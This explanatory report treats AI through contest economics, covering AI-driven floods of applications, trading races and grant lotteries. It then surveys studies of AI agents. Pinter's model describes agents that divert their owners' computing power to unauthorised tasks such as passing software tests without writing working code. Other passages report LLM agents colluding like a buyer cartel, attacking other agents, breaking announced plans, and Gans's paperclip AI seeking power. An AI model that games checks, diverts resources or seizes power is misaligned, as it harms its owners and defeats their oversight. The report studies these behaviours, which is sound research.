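Floods of applications have a similar structure, except that the number of prizes is often fixed. In February 2023, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received five times its usual number of submissions, many of them written by AI, and temporarily stopped accepting new ones. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) reports that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants, which fund early-career scientists, rose by 60.4 percent in a year, but doesn't say how much of this is due to AI.

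Whether such a flood increases the total time spent depends on what applicants do with the time they save. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 grants, each spending 30 days on a proposal, and reviewers spend three days on each one. The total is 33,000 days. If AI halves the writing time and applications rise to 1,600, the total falls to 28,800 days, although the reviewers' share grows from 3,000 to 4,800. If the 1,600 applicants instead use the saved time to polish their proposals, and still spend 30 days each, the total rises to 52,800 days. In both cases an applicant's chance of winning a grant falls from 10 to about 6 percent.

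Reviewers can use AI too, but that may not end the race. In *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, Schneier writes that Brazil's courts began using AI to sort cases, then faced more cases filed with its help. He describes the same pattern in academic journals, open-source software and public comments on regulation. By one 2025 estimate, people used AI to write a fifth of submissions to the US consumer finance regulator. He also sees a benefit, because officials tend to dismiss general comments and AI can help ordinary people write specific ones.

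### Automated trading

The best measurements come from financial markets, where computers were competing long before chatbots existed. When the price of a share index changes in Chicago, the price of a fund that tracks the same index in New York is briefly out of date. The first computer to trade on the difference makes a profit, and a computer that is a millionth of a second slower gets nothing, much like a losing bidder in an all-pay auction.

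Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that as firms got faster, the typical price gap between these two markets went from lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity barely changed. In their model, firms enter until their total spending on speed equals the prize, so if speed becomes cheaper, more firms enter and total spending stays the same.

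Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used records from the London Stock Exchange that included failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data omit. Among the 100 largest companies, they found about one race per minute for each company's shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20 percent of trading volume. The average race was worth about half of the smallest possible price step, but together the races cost investors about 50 pence on every £10,000 traded. The total at stake in the world's stock markets was around $5 billion a year.

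That $5 billion is the prize, V, not what firms spend to win it. The two would be equal if entry were as free as in the 2015 model. But six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses in London, so those firms may keep part of the prize as profit, as Bitcoin miners with cheap electricity do. Nobody has measured D directly, even in this case.

On blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, bots compete to have their transactions processed first. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) documented bots that outbid each other in transaction fees to take the same profitable trade. Their operators paid for faster connections as well, which use up resources, while the fees are a transfer to whoever orders the transactions. Where miners order the transactions, the fees also raise the reward for mining, so miners spend more on machines and part of the transfer is wasted.

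### Polish instead of substance

Making contests easier to fight can also change what kind of work people do. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) model a contest in which each person divides effort between creative and routine work. Both raise the score, but the organiser wants creative work and sees only the score. Skilled people get more out of an hour of creative work than others do. Routine work needs no expertise, and AI makes it more productive.

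A simplified example shows the main result. Suppose an hour of creative work adds 3 points for an expert and 1 for a novice.

| Points from an hour of routine work | What the expert does | What the novice does | Scores per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Creative work | Creative work | 3 and 1 |
| 2 | Creative work | Routine work | 3 and 2 |
| 4 | Routine work | Routine work | 4 and 4 |

As AI improves, scores rise but reveal less and less about skill, and eventually nothing. Qiu and colleagues prove this for a more general model in which each kind of work has diminishing returns. They also find that, compared with a situation in which people care only about their own score, competition leads the least skilled to do more routine work only, while more skilled people do more creative work as well.

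Their evidence comes from 28 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data. They had a language model count the creative and routine techniques in about 1,500 published programs. Stronger contestants used about 50 percent more creative techniques but no more routine ones, and they scored about 4 percent higher. This fits the model, but the contests took place between 2010 and 2021, so they test only its prediction for weak AI. Only about 3 percent of entries came with published code, and the contestants who published it may not be typical. The model also assumes that AI doesn't help with creative work, which is no longer true. If experts are better at directing AI in that work, scores could still reveal skill.

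### Overinvesting in AI agents

Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, models people who pay for education and then applies the results to firms that train AI agents. He assumes earnings rise exponentially with skill, so each extra unit of skill is worth more than the last. In one version, a fraction α of the return to skill comes from being more productive and the rest from being better than rivals. Each person counts the whole return, but society gains only the fraction α, so everyone invests too much.

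To see how much, let average skill be the logarithm of investment, I. Everyone then invests more than the best amount for society by a factor of

(1/α) raised to the power 1/(1 − αc)

where c is the strength of the effect of skill on earnings. If α and c are both 0.5, people invest about 2.5 times too much. If α is 0.8, they invest about 1.45 times too much.

Kuhle argues that exponential returns could make it worthwhile for AI companies to invest as much as they can borrow. He notes that five large technology companies planned to spend about $700 billion on AI in 2026. High spending alone doesn't show that they are overinvesting. They would also spend heavily if they expected customers to pay for useful services, and much of the money buys computers that serve customers. Testing the model would require an estimate of α, which Kuhle does not provide for AI.

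### When cheaper effort is worth the cost

So far we have assumed that both sides use AI equally, but a weaker party may gain more from it. Suppose m = 1, a consumer has a valid $1,000 claim against a company, and a unit of legal work costs the company $1 and the consumer $10. Each would spend about $83, and the consumer would win 9 percent of the time. His expected net gain would be only $8, so even a small filing fee would stop him from claiming. If AI cuts his cost to $1 a unit, each side would spend $250, he would win half the time, and his expected net gain would be $250.

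Total spending has gone up, but a company that expects valid claimants to fight back has less reason to refuse them. If it pays their claims, nobody spends anything on a dispute. Many people don't pursue valid claims. Hoffman reports that fewer than 1 percent of people with certain American health plans appealed when insurers refused their claims, although most of those who did appeal won. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70 percent of people sued for debts lose because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit. A defendant who uses AI to answer such a suit adds to litigation spending but also gives the judge a response to consider.

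Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note that AI agents can lower the cost of enforcing contracts and finding out what people want, while adding new frictions to markets. But businesses can protect their advantage. According to *Consumer Agents* (2026), Amazon and other companies are successfully using lawsuits and technical barriers against consumers who shop with AI agents. Rules against practising law without a licence may also discourage developers from offering legal help. Hoffman cites a concern that insurers can use past claims to predict who won't appeal, which would let them refuse those people's claims.

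*Agentic Inequality* describes two possibilities for firms. Cheap agents could let start-ups do work that used to require many employees, or large firms could use their data and greater numbers of agents to increase their advantage.

### What evidence would help

To tell which effect is larger, researchers would need to measure the total money and time that both sides and the court spend resolving a dispute, and whether the result was right. Counting documents or filings isn't enough, because the count doesn't separate valid claims from worthless ones. To check the results, researchers could give a random sample of files to independent experts who don't know the outcome. If the experts agreed with the decisions more often than before AI, the extra work would be making decisions more accurate.

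For grants and jobs, the equivalent test is whether scores still predict later performance. If they predict it less well while proposals become more polished, applicants are probably spending their effort on appearance. Researchers could separate the effect of AI from that of rising debt or a change of government by comparing courts or funders that introduced page limits or AI rules at different times. For consumers, a useful sign would be that companies refuse fewer valid claims, but nobody can check this without data on refusals. Hoffman proposes that American states require insurers to publish such data.

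### Rules that reduce waste

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions as a solution to the trading race. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price, instead of processing them one at a time. A trader who is a millionth of a second faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last millionth of a second before the auction, which happens one time in 100,000. When several traders see the same news in time, they have to compete by offering a better price, which moves money to other investors instead of using up resources on speed.

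A grant committee can make its judging less decisive. The British Academy, for example, awards some of its grants by drawing lots among proposals that meet a quality threshold. With two equal rivals, lowering the decisiveness parameter m from 1 to 0.5 cuts their total spending from 50 to 25 percent of the prize.

Valvassori Bolgè shows that a lottery can also increase effort. Suppose there are grants for a quarter of applicants, each worth 100, and effort x costs x². If the best proposals win, a quarter of applicants put in an effort of 10 and the rest don't try, so average effort is 2.5. If everyone above a threshold of 5 enters a lottery, all applicants reach it, and average effort is 5. The total cost of effort equals the value of the grants in both cases. Lowering the threshold to 2 reduces that cost to 16 percent of the grants' value, so the lottery saves effort costs only if its threshold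 is low enough. In his model, the lottery no longer maximises effort when scores are very noisy.

AI creates another difficulty for gentle judging, because it makes extra entries easy to produce. If an entry's weight is the square root of the effort behind it (m = 1/2), one entry with an effort of 16 has a weight of 4, but four entries with an effort of 4 each have a combined weight of 8, so an applicant could double his weight by applying under four names. At m = 1, splitting the effort gains nothing. A funder that wants to lower m further therefore has to check who is applying.

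Another option is to share the prize. If the winner gets 75 and the loser 25, only 50 is at stake, and two equal rivals spend 25 in total instead of 50. But Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper prizes, which in their model lead more people to do creative work, although those who still do only routine work do at least as much of it. Sharing makes sense when the effort is mostly worthless to others, and steep prizes when the organiser wants what the effort produces.

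When the prize is a contract to do work, splitting it among suppliers can raise the cost of that work. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, study blockchain networks that buy computing work and want protection against the failure of a single supplier. In their version of a Tullock contest, a larger reward budget spreads the work more evenly but raises its total cost, because less efficient suppliers do more of it. Under another of their rules, each supplier's share is proportional to 1/bᵅ, where b is its bid and the network chooses α. If two suppliers have costs of 1 and 2 and bid truthfully, the work costs 1.33 at α = 1 and 1.06 at α = 4, compared with 1 if the cheaper supplier does everything.

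Information can affect effort too. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* distinguishes suppression, where a leader's extra effort makes the rival's effort less effective, from empowerment, where it makes the rival's effort more effective. Tullock contests always involve suppression. An organiser who wants as much effort as possible should withhold information about contestants' costs under suppression and reveal it under empowerment. An organiser who wants to reduce waste should therefore do the reverse.

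A judge can reduce what the parties gain from their own spending. Curl and colleagues suggest that judges appoint neutral experts, paid by both sides, so that each side gains less from hiring its own. A judge can also appoint a neutral manager, called a special master, to settle discovery disputes before they grow. In extreme cases, a court can ban a party from filing its own documents. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, reports that a Florida appeals court did this to a former lawyer after he allegedly flooded the trial court with filings in his case, many of them AI-generated.

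Finally, an organiser can charge a fee. In the earlier example of free entry, an entry cost of 1 drew ten people, who spent 90 competing for a prize of 100. Suppose that cost is a fee and the organiser raises it to 25. Only two people then enter, and they spend 50 competing and pay 50 in fees. Entrants break even in both cases, but the higher fee turns 40 of wasted effort into money that the organiser can use, for example to pay reviewers. The organiser also has fewer applications to read. But a fee keeps out people who can't afford it, including some whom AI had just enabled to take part. Refunding it to everyone whose claim or proposal turns out to be reasonable would help those who can pay it upfront.

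## What do AI agents do when they can produce or take?

In the cases so far, people and companies mostly decided how hard to fight, and AI reduced the resources it took. An AI agent that controls money, computing power or other programs can make that decision itself. Two economists have modelled how such an agent would choose, and several research groups have put language models into auctions and small simulated worlds where they can bid, work or attack.

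### An AI that can buy power

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Gans places this AI in a jungle economy, where a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one holds. The AI starts with no power but can spend resources to gain some.

Suppose that people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest. An AI with power y, between 0 and 1, can take 100y units. If reaching power y uses 40y² units, each increase in power gains the AI more than it uses, so the AI continues until it is stronger than everyone. It takes all 100 units, uses 40 to gain power and turns the other 60 into paperclips. If power requires four times as many units, the AI stops at a power of about 0.31, takes 31 units and uses half of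 them to gain power.

The appropriation share is 40 percent in the first case, although people lose everything. They do nothing to defend themselves because Gans fixes their strength in advance, whereas in Hirshleifer's model each side chooses its fighting effort taking the other's into account.

Gans then asks how the AI would gain this power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To become powerful, the paperclip AI would have to switch on a power-seeking AI, which would be stronger than it and could take its resources too. If the paperclip AI has 10 units of resources from trade, it can make paperclips from them, or it can switch on the power-seeking AI and risk ending up with none, so it leaves that AI off. It can safely switch on AIs that look for better ways to make paperclips, because they have no power to take anything. Gans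 concludes that such an AI would get resources only through voluntary trade, and that people would be no worse off for its existence.

The argument holds only if the paperclip AI has as much trouble controlling its successors as people have controlling it. Gans considers whether it could give the power-seeking AI the goal of handing over whatever it takes, but replies that the new AI could never be sure it had enough power and would keep using resources to gain more. He accepts that the restraint disappears if a single AI can improve itself and keep its original goal. An AI that could make a stronger copy of itself with the same goal would also avoid the problem, because Gans defines a control problem as one that arises only between agents with different interests. The model also doesn't rule out a person switching on a power-seeking AI directly.

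### Agents that divert their owners' computing power

An AI agent can also take something much smaller, such as some of the computing capacity its owner gave it for other work. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose agents split this capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. Each agent values both the firm's profit and a score from the unauthorised task, which might be passing a software test without writing software that does what the owner wanted.

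The agent diverts capacity until

(share of profit the firm expects to keep) × (extra profit from one more unit of useful work) = (extra score from one more unit of diversion)

Market prices restrain diversion through the second term. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. With useful computing capacity scarcer and labour cheaper, one more unit of useful work earns more profit.

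The first term can have the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the risk of a common loss, which destroys part of everyone's output but doesn't change the agents' scores. He cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reminder that unauthorised actions by AI agents can harm other firms. If a loss is likely, profit becomes worth less to the agent while the score is worth the same, so the agent diverts more, which makes the loss even more likely.

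In one of Pinter's numerical examples, a common loss destroys 99 percent of output, and the same economy has three equilibria. The table gives the amount of diversion in each equilibrium and the output his equations imply, relative to an economy without diversion.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss | Output people can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
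| 35% | 83% | 92% | 17% |
| 87% | 99% | 67% | 2% |

Between the first row and the last, the profit from one more unit of useful work rises fivefold, but the share of profit that firms expect to keep falls by a factor of almost 40. If a common loss were impossible, the agents would divert only about 1.4 percent. The middle equilibrium is unstable, so small changes in agents' expectations move them away from it. If agents valued the score about 18 percent more, only a high-diversion equilibrium would remain.

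Pinter chose these numbers to show that several equilibria are possible. He then asked leading language models for more plausible numbers, and their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with little diversion. This is a weak test, because the estimates are guesses at quantities that nobody has measured.

Whether diversion counts as appropriation depends on the task. If agents use the diverted capacity to get credit for work they haven't done, that is appropriation, and its share of AI capacity would be 3, 35 or 87 percent in the three equilibria. Capacity wasted on a pointless task is a loss to the owner but not appropriation. Owners' spending on checking their agents would count as defence. Pinter finds that more checking by all firms does not always leave people better off, because it raises wages and so makes useful work less profitable, but moving some money from new AI capacity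 to checking can help.

Better ploughs didn't change how much the two farmers fought. In Pinter's model, however, the agent diverts less when useful work becomes more productive, because its score doesn't grow with output.

### Contests for a fixed prize

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource, such as network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids, which makes this a Tullock contest with m = 1. In their two-agent example, the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, so in equilibrium each bids 0.5 and the dissipation rate, D, is 50 percent.

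Yao and colleagues report that bids settled at the equilibrium when the prompt told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only. They then tried a prompt for a ten-round contest, which explained that if all agents cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and save money. It advised agents to bid well below the equilibrium, match low bids and punish high ones. In one round the two agents bid 0.1 and 0.2, so D was 15 percent. The lower bidder then stayed at 0.1 so that its rival might come down too. If the rival had stayed at 0.2, the lower bidder would have earned 0.94 in that round by bidding about 0.43, compared with 0.57 by bidding 0.1.

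The agents cooperated, but the prompt had told them how. This advice played much the same role as talking beforehand does among people. Without it, agents with a goal spanning several rounds changed their bids only slowly, and the results depended on where they started. In larger groups, agents cooperated if they were shown each other's bids, but behaved erratically if they were shown only the total. The total is all an agent needs to calculate its own profit, so an agent maximizing only its profit should have behaved the same way in both cases.

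Low bids also don't save society anything here, because the bids are transfers to whoever runs the network. Agents that agree to bid less are acting like a cartel of buyers. Yao and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a second game, in which two agents choose how much to produce. Both started at the equilibrium output of 5 and had cut it to 3.75 by the fifth round, which raised their joint profit. If the agents were selling to the public, buyers would pay higher prices and get less output.

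The agents in the bidding game have no budget and nothing to produce, so we can't calculate an appropriation share. We can still calculate D whenever the bids are known.

The same is true of the all-pay auction, which is one of 38 games in the largest set of tests. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers and collected about 827,000 decisions. An index of competitiveness varied little between models, from 0.28 to 0.38. But the index combines four games, including two auctions in which losers pay nothing, and Affonso does not report the all-pay bids separately.

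The full data are public, so somebody could check them against the theory, which predicts that two equal bidders will each bid half the prize on average, with a standard deviation of about 29 percent of the prize. The check would need to cover the spread as well as the average, because an agent that bid exactly half every time would also average one half.

This check would work only for the 16 mostly cheaper models, which played against each other. The nine more advanced ones played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and opponent. Against a rival that always bids 30, the best reply is to bid slightly more than 30, not to bid at random. Against a rival that follows the equilibrium strategy, any bid up to the value of the prize is a best reply.

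### Farmers and robbers

The simulated worlds come closer to Hirshleifer's model, because their agents can produce as well as take. An early example, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model. Nine agents each started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and each ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, an agent could farm, offer a trade, try to rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery could concede or resist, and its chance of winning if it resisted depended on the two agents' strength. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior and was supposed to protect it from others.

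In all four runs of the basic version, every agent eventually submitted to a single ruler. Dai and colleagues compare this to the political theory of Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people would accept an absolute ruler to escape a war of all against all. Over 85 runs, including many with altered settings, the agents' actions changed as follows:

| Share of all actions | Before there was one ruler | Afterwards |
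|---|---|---|
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Offering a trade | 13% | 23% |
| Robbery | 39% | 4% |

Farming and robbing each use up an agent's action for the day, so the share of actions spent on robbery is a rough appropriation share. It falls from 39 to 4 percent. Resisting a robber is a form of defence, though it doesn't use up a daily action. If each act of resistance counts as one more action, the combined share of robbery and resistance falls from 54 to 5 percent.

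Much of this change comes from the rules. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its subordinates with it, so the number of independent groups could only fall. Subordinates also could not refuse when a superior robbed them. If the ruler of a group of nine committed all the remaining robberies, it would rob on a third of its turns and meet no resistance. The low appropriation share would then partly reflect how easy taking had become.

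The prompts also pushed agents towards robbery. They described the agents as self-centred and gave each one a numerical level of aggressiveness and of desire for more than it needed, although changing these numbers had little effect. Hunger is a poor explanation for the robberies, because an agent with 10 units of land grew 5 units of food on an average day of farming and needed only 1.

### A world where attacking is free

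In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid based on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from the 1990s. The agents move around the grid and lose energy with every step. They can collect more energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it has. Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents no goal and no character description.

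In the harshest test, two adjacent agents each had 20 units of energy and no way to find more. The table shows how often each of eight models attacked or shared, and how often it attacked when the prompt also said "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked in a "game" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
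| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. If each model had six trials with the extra sentence and six without it, GPT-4o attacked in one trial with the sentence and five without. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 percent of the time. They also write in their discussion that Gemini 2.5 Flash refrained from attacking only when the sentence was absent, which contradicts the table.

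Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a sign of a survival instinct that models learn from human writing. But the rules list no energy loss for attacking, so an agent that cared only about lasting longer would attack at once, and five of the eight models never did. In another test, agents could reach treasure only by crossing a zone that the prompt described as deadly. Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead, although it had attacked in half of the scarcity trials. A general drive to survive would not explain both results. The results also don't support their claim that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

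Attacks are clearly appropriation, but they take no effort, so their appropriation share is close to zero. The two starving agents also had nothing to produce. In a larger version with up to 60 agents and plenty of energy to collect, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still attacked sometimes. Collecting one energy source brought in 50 units and usually took a few moves. Killing an agent that held 343 units, as one did in a sample prompt, would bring in almost seven times as much with no effort, and the victim could not defend itself. Comparing the energy agents took with the energy they collected would be more informative than an effort share, but Masumori and Ikegami show the attacks only as graphs over time.

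### A world with weapons

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which weapons do have a downside. Twenty agents, all run by GPT-5 mini, build industrial and military blocks for up to 40 turns. Both kinds of block also wear down a shared environment, and every agent loses if it runs out.

An agent wins an attack if it has more military blocks than its target. Both sides lose as many military blocks as the target had, and the winner can take one industrial block for each military block it has left. An attacker with 8 military blocks that faces 5 loses 5 and can take up to 3 industrial blocks. If it faces only 1, it loses 1 and can take up to 7. An attacker gains more blocks than it loses only if it has more than twice as many military blocks as its target. The stronger side always wins, as in an all-pay auction, but it loses only as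 many military blocks as the weaker side had, as in a war of attrition.

When agents could see what their neighbours owned, the number of attacks nearly tripled, as one would expect if agents were looking for weakly armed targets. When they could also announce their next attack, attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run. A run with 20 agents and 40 turns allows at most 800 attacks, so agents attacked on at least 42 percent of their available turns. The true rate is higher, because many agents lost all their industry and dropped out. Even without permission to lie, agents did something other than what they had announced 44 percent of the time, usually by not carrying out a threatened attack or by attacking someone else.

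This is the best of these worlds for measuring an appropriation share because agents use resources to build either industry or weapons. Each agent starts with 5 military blocks out of 20, or 25 percent. Bhandary and colleagues recorded the number of blocks of each type every turn and how often agents chose each kind of production, but they do not report what share went to weapons. Calculating it from their records would require counting weapons destroyed in battle, since leaving them out could give the most violent runs the lowest shares.

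They also falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the environment, when it could only slow the damage. An agent that believed this had less reason to worry about the damage from building weapons, so agents that knew the truth might have built fewer.

### Prompts, model versions and missing comparisons

The results of these experiments depend on the prompt and settings as well as the model. One added sentence seemed to cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83 to 17 percent, and advice on cooperation lowered bids to well below the equilibrium. In the world of farmers and robbers, Dai and colleagues changed a setting that limits a model to its more probable answers. At one value, agents only robbed and resisted, which raised the appropriation share to 100 percent. In the simulated job market, GPT-5 agents won more work with a different prompt. Companies can choose the prompt and settings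 for the agents they deploy, so results from one experiment may be a poor guide to how another company's agents will behave.

The model version matters as well. In Affonso's ten cooperation games, which include several forms of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 nano. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 percent over about the same period. GPT-5 mini, the only model tested in the world with weapons, cooperated just 6 percent of the time in Affonso's games, so a different model might have attacked much less. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 71.5 percent, but it played only against fixed strategies, so its figure isn't directly comparable. All the models in these experiments are older than the strongest ones now in use, and the opposite trends at OpenAI and Google make it hard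 to guess whether newer models take more or less.

Some models also cooperate only while it can still benefit them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer respond. In Yao and colleagues' production game, an agent similarly went back to maximising its own profit in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the final round. An experiment that stops before agents expect it to could miss this difference.

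Few of the studies estimate how much taking self-interest alone would produce. Before there was a ruler, agents in the *Artificial Leviathan* world spent 39 percent of their actions on robbery. In Hirshleifer's model with nine equal agents and m = 1, the equilibrium share devoted to fighting is 89 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a robber takes from one victim, while Hirshleifer's agents fight over a common pool. But without an equilibrium for the *Artificial Leviathan* world, we can't tell whether 39 percent is more or less than self-interest would produce. Yao and colleagues do compare their agents with an equilibrium, though in a game without production.

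As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of language models and people in the same Tullock contest or all-pay auction. Affonso compares models with people in other games, using averages from earlier studies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, for example, people cooperate about 37 percent of the time, near the middle of the models' range. Contests would be a more demanding test, because people in them usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. If models did too, they might have learned this from human writing. But if models spent the equilibrium amount, as Gemini Pro did when its prompt mentioned only the current round, replacing human contestants with AI agents could reduce spending even though effort had become cheaper.

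## How could the appropriation share of AI agents be measured?

Measuring a group's appropriation share requires adding up all the effort its members spend on taking and guarding. The most ambitious attempt for a human economy, *An Estimate of Resource Expenditures on Transfer Activity in the United States* (Laband and Sophocleus, 1992), added up what Americans spent in 1985 to bring about or prevent transfers that were neither trade nor charity. This spending, private and government, came to nearly $1 trillion. National output was just over $4 trillion, so the appropriation share was about a quarter.

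The output figure already includes many of these expenses, and Laband and Sophocleus suggest they arguably shouldn't count as output. Subtracting the whole trillion from output would raise the share from a quarter to about a third. But the denominator of the appropriation share is all the resources people have, including those they spend on fighting, so a quarter is the better figure to compare with the models.

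The total depends heavily on what is counted. When the same two economists published their first estimates in *The social cost of rent-seeking* (1988), the journal's editor added a note that the weaknesses were obvious but that he could think of no way to do better. A later book by Laband and George McClintock put the total for 1997 at $549 billion, only about 6 percent of output. Taking and guarding in the United States are unlikely to have fallen by three quarters in twelve years, so most of the difference probably comes from what the two studies counted.

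Edgar Browning, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, lists its largest items, including $154 billion for defence, $92 billion for injury and similar lawsuits, and $51 billion for preparing tax returns and keeping tax records. Lobbying is only $7.5 billion. Browning objects that few economists consider defence and police a complete waste. That is a good reason not to call the total waste, but a lock still counts as appropriation even when buying it is sensible. His objection to the tax item is more serious, because someone who fills in a tax return correctly is neither taking nor guarding anything.

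Military spending is easier to find. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks it, puts the world total for 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 percent of world output. That figure leaves out police, locks, lawsuits and lobbying. Skaperdas and Vaidya add that official figures omit some spending on intelligence, long-term care of veterans and research that is civilian only in name. But military research contributed to the internet and computers, so part of the spending was also production.

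### Working backwards from the prize

Lobbying is harder to count than tanks because much of it is hidden. Some researchers have looked for indirect signs of it, such as a high proportion of lawyers in the population or an unusual number of expensive restaurants and golf courses in a capital city. Hillman and Ursprung call this evidence "limited and impressionistic".

The alternative is to estimate the value of the prize and assume that people spend that full amount competing for it, as Krueger did for India. Tollison reports that Krueger also estimated the loss from Turkish import licences at 15 percent of output, and that the legal scholar Richard Posner estimated a loss of up to 3 percent of output from monopolies created by regulation in the United States.

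The accuracy of these figures depends on the assumed dissipation rate, D. Two equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 could spend a total of 25, 50 or 100, depending on the kind of contest. *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (del Rosal, 2019), a review, found that dissipation was far from complete in the studies that tested it. Estimates that assume a D of 100 percent are therefore probably too high.

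Taxes cause an error in the other direction. In *Rent seeking and the excess burden of taxation*, Kahana and Klunover show that contest models understate the cost to society when contestants could have earned taxed income instead. If a lobbyist gives up work worth 100, on which he would have paid 30 in tax, he loses only 70 himself. A model of his choices therefore counts a cost of 70 and omits the 30 the government loses.

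Even if spending is known exactly, D can be hard to interpret when an extra unit of the prize is worth less to someone who already has a lot. Dickson and colleagues therefore propose a more general measure:

general D = (best possible total benefit − actual total benefit) / best possible total benefit

Benefits here are the contestants' gains minus the cost of their effort. If each unit of the prize is always worth 1 to everybody, the formula gives the ordinary D.

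Suppose instead that z units of computing time are worth 6√z to an agent, and that two agents share the available time in proportion to their effort. If there are 2 units, each agent spends 1.5 in equilibrium, and the ordinary D is 150 percent. If there are 200 units, each spends 15, and D is only 15 percent. The general measure is 25 percent in both cases, because the agents lose a quarter of what they would have gained by splitting the time equally without a contest. It is therefore better for comparing small and large prizes.

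The general measure includes both what contestants spend and the loss when a prize goes to someone who values it less. The two contestants who valued a prize at 400 and 100 spent 80 between them, and another 60 was lost on average because the one who valued it at 100 sometimes won. The general measure is therefore 140/400, or 35 percent.

The drawback is that researchers have to know how much each contestant values every outcome. They can set these values in a simulation, but for an agent working in a real company, they would have to estimate what each outcome is worth to the company.

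### What researchers have already done with agents' logs

AI agents are easier to observe than lobbyists because software can record every step they take. Researchers already sort these records by activity, though for other purposes. In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) recorded every call to the language model while a team of GPT-5 agents wrote 30 programs. They counted tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that AI companies charge for. On average, the agents used 59.4 percent of the tokens to review code and 8.6 percent to write the first version. Salim and Khatoonabadi acknowledge that the agents' activities could be sorted in other ways.

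In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided a coding agent's work on 500 tasks into five phases, such as exploring the code and fixing the fault, and calculated the cost of each phase in dollars. Rereading was the largest cost in every phase, because the agent sends everything it has seen so far back to the model at each step. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that search for security flaws, reports the tokens billed during each activity, which similarly include earlier material as well as new reasoning.

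Other researchers have identified taking without measuring the resources agents devote to it. In the simulation in *Human Values Matter* (2026), attacking another agent to seize its resources is a separate action from giving a gift or merging two factories, so taking can be identified directly. But a failed attack has no effect on the attacker. *TerraLingua* (2026) labelled agents' behaviour after the fact and found that conflict, deception, killing and territorial claims were rare. Aggression was highest in the version of the world with plenty of food. These are counts of acts, so a quick insult has the same weight as a long campaign.

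As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have combined these methods by sorting agents' actions into production and appropriation and then pricing the effort.

### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It begins with a list of who initially holds resources such as money, files and computing time, and who has permission to use them. Without this list, an observer could not tell whether an action is production or taking.

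The next step is to sort every action into one of four categories. Suppose a group of agents uses resources that cost 1,000 units in total:

| Category | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Writing software that a client has ordered | 620 |
| Persuasion | Convincing a client to choose this agent over a rival | 180 |
| Defence | Checking whether other agents have tampered with files | 120 |
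| Taking | Using computing time that belongs to another agent | 80 |

Planning and failed attempts go in the same category as the action they were meant to achieve. Hillman and Long point out that thieves use up time and resources before anyone knows which of them will succeed. If ten agents try to take the same file and one gets it, counting only the successful theft would leave out the other nine agents' effort.

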